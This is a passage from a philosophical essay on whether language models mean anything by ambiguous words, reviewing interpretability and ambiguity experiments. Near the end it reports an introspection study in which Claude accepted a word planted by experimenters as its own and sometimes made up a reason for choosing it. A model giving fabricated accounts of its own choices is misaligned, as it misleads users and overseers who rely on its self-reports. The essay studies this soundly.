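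The other question is whether "pain" keeps its human meaning when a model uses it. It does if words inherit their reference from human use. A woman born unable to feel pain can say that her brother is in pain. If she said that she was in pain herself, her claim would be false, but "pain" would still have its ordinary meaning. A model might be in the same position. Chalmers (2025) allows that the systems we talk to may lack "full-scale concepts", but reference may not require them, since Lucy could refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

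Conceptual role semantics gives less reason for confidence that a chatbot's "pain" means pain. People's use of the word is connected to flinching, nursing an injury and wanting the feeling to stop, and a text-only chatbot can do little more than write about these things. Its "pain" might therefore express a different or thinner concept. Usage could also drift, as it did with "Madagascar". If developers trained a chatbot to output "I am in pain" whenever its processors overheated, and users came to rely on this, the words might eventually mean that the processors were too hot, and the reports could then all be true even if the chatbot had never felt pain.

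## What experiments show about whether models settle on one reading

Several positions depend on what happens inside a network when it produces an ambiguous sentence. Stone and Stojnić's position requires an internal state that corresponds to one word or structure rather than another. Such a state might also count as an implicit intention in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's sense. Researchers can look for these states and alter them to see what changes.

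### Word senses inside the network

A word such as "bat" has a single vector only at the start, before the network's layers combine it with the context. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed the vectors of ambiguous words through three models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5-32B. They compared each word's vectors in pairs of sentences such as "The car trunk holds luggage" and "The tree trunk grows tall". The distance between two vectors **a** and **b** was

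$$d(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=1-\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b}{\lVert\mathbf a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf b\rVert}$$

which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. In Qwen the typical distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42. The predictions for the next word kept diverging until the end, so the network had not lost the distinction.

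Scott and colleagues also replaced the vector in one sentence with the vector from the other. For words with unrelated meanings, after a swap in the late layers, at least 95 per cent of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the vector came from. A high match is expected there, because a network computes its next prediction from the last layer's vector for the latest token, so swapping that vector swaps the prediction too. Swaps in the middle layers, which produced a match of 66 to 79 per cent, are more informative because later layers can still draw on the rest of the sentence that received the vector.

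Some of the sentence pairs are a problem, though. These models read from left to right, so the vector for a word can't reflect anything that comes after it. One pair that Scott and colleagues kept for two of the models begins "The crane waded" and "The crane lifted". At "crane" the network has seen the same two words in both sentences, and its vectors must be identical. Pairs like this can't show a network separating a bird from a machine, which makes the averages hard to interpret. (They also wrote a pair for "bat", but it failed their checks for every model.)

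Even in the better pairs, the vectors might differ because one sentence is about cars and the other about forests. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances. But those two sentences contain the same words. A better control would be two sentences about tree trunks that share few other words.

*Perturbation* (2026) comes closer to this. It tested 20 ambiguous words, using 100 sentences for each, split equally between the word's senses. The method replaces the word in one sentence with the nonsense word "glam", has the model learn from the change, and measures how that learning affects other sentences. The effects grouped the sentences by sense. Sentences with the same sense differed in their other words, so shared vocabulary is a less likely explanation, though sentences about tree trunks,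 for example, do tend to mention similar things.

Deliberately altering how a model represents a sense of a word can have very little effect on its output. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) added a set of sense vectors to a model and strengthened one that represented "article" as a piece of writing. In its example, related words such as "essay" and "piece" became more likely, but their combined probability rose by only 0.0000004, too little for a reader to notice.

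These studies undermine the argument that a model can't distinguish two kinds of bat because the word starts with one vector. They also give Stone and Stojnić better evidence than the studies of BERT, which can use the words on both sides of a gap. But an intentionalist can point out that a model computes its vector for "bat" only after the program has drawn the token, so that vector can't have led the model to output the word. It can influence only later tokens. For a sense to guide the choice of the word, the network must already represent that sense at the preceding token.

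### Instructions that go against familiar wording

A network may track only which words usually occur together, and separate senses as a by-product. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by inventing rules whose correct results look very unlike ordinary text. They described each rule in English, gave no examples of correct output, and ran each of five models 50 times.

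In one set of tests, Zimmerman and colleagues asked models for a story of about 20 sentences. One prompt asked for ordinary English. A second also asked for ordinary English but listed letter pairs that are rare in English. A third presented the same letter pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models just repeated whatever was in the prompt, the last two prompts should have had similar effects. The table gives the median percentage of letter pairs in the stories that came from the rare list, for the three models whose outputs the researchers cleaned up before counting.

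| Model | Ordinary story | Rare pairs listed, English requested | Rare pairs as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |

Merely listing the letter pairs had a small effect, while instructing the models to use them had a very large one. The difference between these two conditions was not reliable for Llama, the only model not trained to follow instructions.

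Another rule required each sentence to have a second, irrelevant verb ending in "-qw". All five models produced such verbs. When a stricter version required the second verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first, their verb pairs became less similar. A third kind of rule specified a translation system. In its hardest version, the correct answers shared no characters with the prompt, but some models still matched them exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight collections of training text for strings from their prompts and answers, and found nothing to suggest that the models had seen the tasks before.

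These results are hard to explain by which tokens usually follow which, so they count against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's suggestion that a model's implicit beliefs could concern only statistical relations between tokens. But Zimmerman and colleagues see no sharp line between learning patterns and grasping meaning, so a sceptic can describe rule-following as the use of more abstract patterns. The sceptic can also say that following an instruction doesn't require meaning anything by the result, since a word processor follows one when it replaces every "colour" with "color". That comparison is only partly fair, because a word processor needs its command in a fixed format, while these models worked from descriptions in ordinary English with varied wording.

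Tests based on strict rules may also reveal little about ordinary language. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that people understand phrases through a vast network of flexible, context-dependent patterns. Green tea, for example, is more yellow than green, and a green card shows that its holder may live in the United States. If this account is right, a model may use English well even if it fails to apply an invented translation rule, and applying the rule correctly shows a skill that using English seldom requires.

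In the story test, the prompt determined whether the letter pairs were a distraction or a language, much as a question about flying mammals selects one sense of "bat". So the experiment is good evidence that a model's output can depend on what the context requires, but the original retirement paragraph has no such context.

### Recognising ambiguity

A person who notices that her sentence is ambiguous can usually say which reading she meant. Researchers have mostly studied whether models can recognise that somebody else's sentence has more than one reading, which is a different ability.

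Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, built the first large test of how models handle ambiguity. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 pairs of sentences, about a third of them ambiguous. "John and Anna are married", for example, may mean that they are married to each other or that each has a spouse. GPT-4, then the strongest model available, had to write out the different readings. Human judges accepted its answers 32 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the answers in the dataset.

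They also asked models whether a sentence *may* mean a given reading, does *not necessarily* mean it, *cannot* mean it, or can *only* mean it. GPT-4 got 63 per cent of these true-or-false questions right, where guessing would get 50. For 76 per cent of the pairs of readings, it affirmed that the sentence could mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second. A person who answered like this would seem to have no stable view of what the sentence meant, but GPT-4's answers could instead reflect a tendency to answer "true" to this kind of question.

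Their third test looked at continuations. They sampled 100 continuations *c* of each clarified version *d* of an ambiguous sentence *a*, and calculated how much less expected these were after the ambiguous sentence:

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\log\frac{P(c_j\mid d)}{P(c_j\mid a)}$$

A model passed if this figure was lower for every real reading than for a sentence with one noun replaced. FLAN-T5 passed in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance, but did little better than guessing on the true-or-false questions. Its continuations allowed for both readings of a sentence even though its answers didn't identify them. This is awkward for the direct dispositional view, which counts both answers and continuations as relevant dispositions and has no obvious way to rank them.

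GPT-4's scores on AmbiEnt are old, but later studies have found similar gaps between tests. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, used sentences such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope", which has the same structure as "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase". They also changed the last noun to create variants. "Binoculars" keeps both readings plausible, while "book" leaves only one, because a book isn't used for seeing. Four small models were right between 36 and 53 per cent of the time when asked whether such sentences were ambiguous. Gemma scored highest, but it nearly always answered yes.

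Karamolegkou and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the vectors inside two of these models. On 142 variants of the telescope sentence, it distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous sentences with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They conclude that the models contain information about ambiguity but don't use it in their answers. However, they made the ambiguous variants by substituting synonyms, so a classifier that only detected words for optical instruments might have done as well. Even perfect accuracy would not show that the model had selected a reading.

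Models also tend not to mention ambiguities that they can identify. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the questions, they typically answered more than 95 per cent of them, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5 per cent of the time.

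More recent models behave similarly. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gave ambiguous requests to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two open models, without warning them of the ambiguity. The models usually tried to answer in their first turn and often assumed a reading the simulated user had not intended. Training can change this behaviour. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trained a small model that covered every valid alternative in 74 per cent of cases, against 16 per cent for GPT-5.4. Instructions help too. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 92 per cent of the ambiguities that Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified in business tasks were ones the researchers had planted, but the prompt had told it to find exactly three.

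A model's wrong assumption about what a question refers to can be evidence of whether it settled on one reading. If a model answers "Who played Annie?" with the name of the girl who played her in the 1982 film, an interpretationist can say that it took the question to be about that film. A critic can say that the name was just the likeliest continuation, and that nothing in the network had selected the film. One could test these accounts by then asking the model "Who directed it?" An answer about the 1982 film would give the interpretationist some support, although the first answer would by then be part of the text the model was continuing.

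### Whether the answers are stable

Pronouns are the hardest case for anyone who thinks that intentions are unnecessary, as in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of Sita, Maya and the red glasses. Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Correct-Detect*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 1,930 sentences with two possible referents for a pronoun. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", most people take "he" to be Matthew. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", "she" could be either woman. The answer options ranged from definitely one person to definitely the other, with "mostly ambiguous" in between.

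People agreed with one another on 22 per cent of the clear sentences and 9 per cent of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o gave the same answer on three runs for 43 per cent of the clear sentences and 40 per cent of the ambiguous ones. This consistency is weak evidence that the model settles on a referent, whether or not people can, because answering "mostly ambiguous" three times also counts as consistent, and so does always choosing the first person mentioned.

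How a newer model reads a word can depend on how long it reasons. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, describes a patient whose doctor has raised their dose from 15 to 20 milligrams. An assistant recommends 25 and has to name the "previous dose" to go back to if there are side effects. The correct answer is 20, the dose just before the proposed change, but the patient's record has a field labelled "Previous Dose: 15mg". The experiment had a model judge whether a fictional grader was right to dispute a fictional assistant's choice.

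GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest reasoning setting, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The low score is far enough below chance that it is what one would expect if the model nearly always took "previous" to refer to the labelled field. If it did, then on the direct dispositional view GPT-5.2 had one fairly settled reading without reasoning and another with it. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 0.94 at every setting. But the test used only ten basic scenarios, and Ekekezie found that models that erred tended to rely on surface cues, so a label may have influenced the verdict without the model consistently adopting a reading.

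The models in these studies interpreted text that someone else had supplied. Based on the results, anyone questioning a model about a sentence it had just produced could include some questions whose right answer is "neither" and keep the reasoning setting fixed. If the answers still agreed, the direct dispositional view would have the stable disposition it needs. An intentionalist would want to know whether anything had selected that reading before the questions began.

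### Measuring the spread of meanings

Instead of comparing the wording of a model's answers, one can compare what they mean. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed a measure of this kind in 2023, in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They sample several answers to a question and use another model to judge which ones mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. If $p_i$ is the share of the probability that goes to group *i*, the semantic entropy is

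$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Semantic entropy is 0 if all of a model's answers mean the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups with different meanings. Researchers mainly use it to detect answers that a model has probably made up.

For the invented results on the retirement sentence, the entropy is about 0.40 when 92 of 100 answers name the company. When 55 name the company and 45 name the executive, it is about 0.99, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups.

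However, the measure can't explain why the answers mean what they do. The second model can group "the company was" with "it was the firm" only by treating both as English, with their usual meanings. Someone who doubts that outputs mean anything will say that the groups reflect how the second model, or the people who check its judgements, sort text. This isn't a problem for the modest version of the direct view, which relies on public language to supply the possible readings. But defenders of the ambitious version, on which dispositions give words even their standing meanings, can't use semantic entropy without assuming the meanings they have to explain.

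Semantic entropy measures variation between answers, so it can also miss ambiguity within a single answer. If a model output "She left the company in a strong position" 100 times, the sentences would all go into one group and the entropy would be 0, even though there may be nothing in Millière and Buckner's original paragraph that settles what any of them means.

*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two sources of variation in a medical setting, where models turn questions into database queries. The answers may vary because the question has several interpretations, or because a model gives unstable answers even when the interpretation is fixed. The method samples three answers for each of two or three interpretations and measures the spread both overall and within each interpretation. In information theory, the part of the spread due to interpretation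 is

$$I(R;\text{reading})=H(R)-H(R\mid\text{reading})$$

where *R* is the answer. This helps with Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from random sampling, since it shows how inconsistent answers can arise without any ambiguity. But in the main experiment the list of interpretations came with the dataset, and another model judged which answers meant the same. People had already done the work of saying what the questions could mean.

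### Choosing a word in advance

The rhyming experiment that Beckmann and Butlin discuss is more direct evidence that a network can select something before producing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report that when they suppressed Claude's early "rabbit" state, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. So the state helped produce the later word and wasn't just a sign that the word was likely.

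This answers part of the objection about the order of events. If a network can represent "rabbit" before it outputs the word, it could presumably represent the animal rather than the sporting equipment before it outputs "bat". This also makes the comparison with human speech more plausible, because Stojnić's account of word selection starts from something the speaker has in mind before she speaks.

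But a rhyme depends on how a word sounds, and a model could plan to end a line with "bat" without selecting either sense of the word. The "rabbit" state probably involved meaning as well, since a rabbit suits a line about a carrot. An opponent could still say that choosing a word in advance is different from choosing a reading for a whole sentence. To test the retirement sentence, researchers would need to find a state that represents the company's finances before the model writes "in a strong position", and then alter that state. If the model then wrote about the executive's prospects, or avoided the sentence altogether, that would be good evidence that the state had selected the company reading.

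Even this would not establish a communicative intention. Suppose a satnav announces "Turn left at the bank" because its map shows a bank branch at that corner. The map record caused the announcement and settles that "bank" doesn't mean a riverbank. But the satnav doesn't intend the driver to believe something by recognising that it intends her to. A state that selects a reading is enough for Stone and Stojnić. It may also be enough for the implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe, if the state represents its subject in the way they require. Grice's account also requires an aim directed at an audience.

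### Recognising its own words

If a model's answer about an earlier sentence depends only on the text, it can't report which reading it chose unless the text shows it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested whether a model draws on anything more. He asked Claude to respond to a sentence, inserted an unrelated word such as "bread" into its reply, and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Claude usually apologised and called the word an accident.

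Lindsey then added Claude's representation of bread to its internal activity at a point before the planted word. Claude accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the altered states must have caused the change in its answers. This suggests that Claude at least sometimes compared the word with what its earlier states had favoured. Lindsey stressed that this ability was unreliable and depended heavily on context.

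The finding gives some support to treating a model's explanations as evidence of an earlier selection. It also shows that this evidence can mislead, because Claude claimed to have intended a word that the experimenter had planted. People make similar mistakes about why they chose something, so interpretationists need not conclude that the model has no intentions, but they shouldn't rely solely on its claim that it meant something.

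The test also works only because the planted word was surprising. If an experimenter planted a sentence that the model would probably have written anyway, the model's earlier states would already favour those words, and there would be no mismatch to detect. So the test couldn't distinguish the model's own retirement sentence from a journalist's identical one.

Ekekezie cites other research in which models recognised their own writing and rated it more highly than other text. That may be more like recognising one's own handwriting than knowing what one meant. A journalist who finds an old note that says only "bat in window" can tell from the handwriting that she wrote it, but she may not know which kind of bat she meant.
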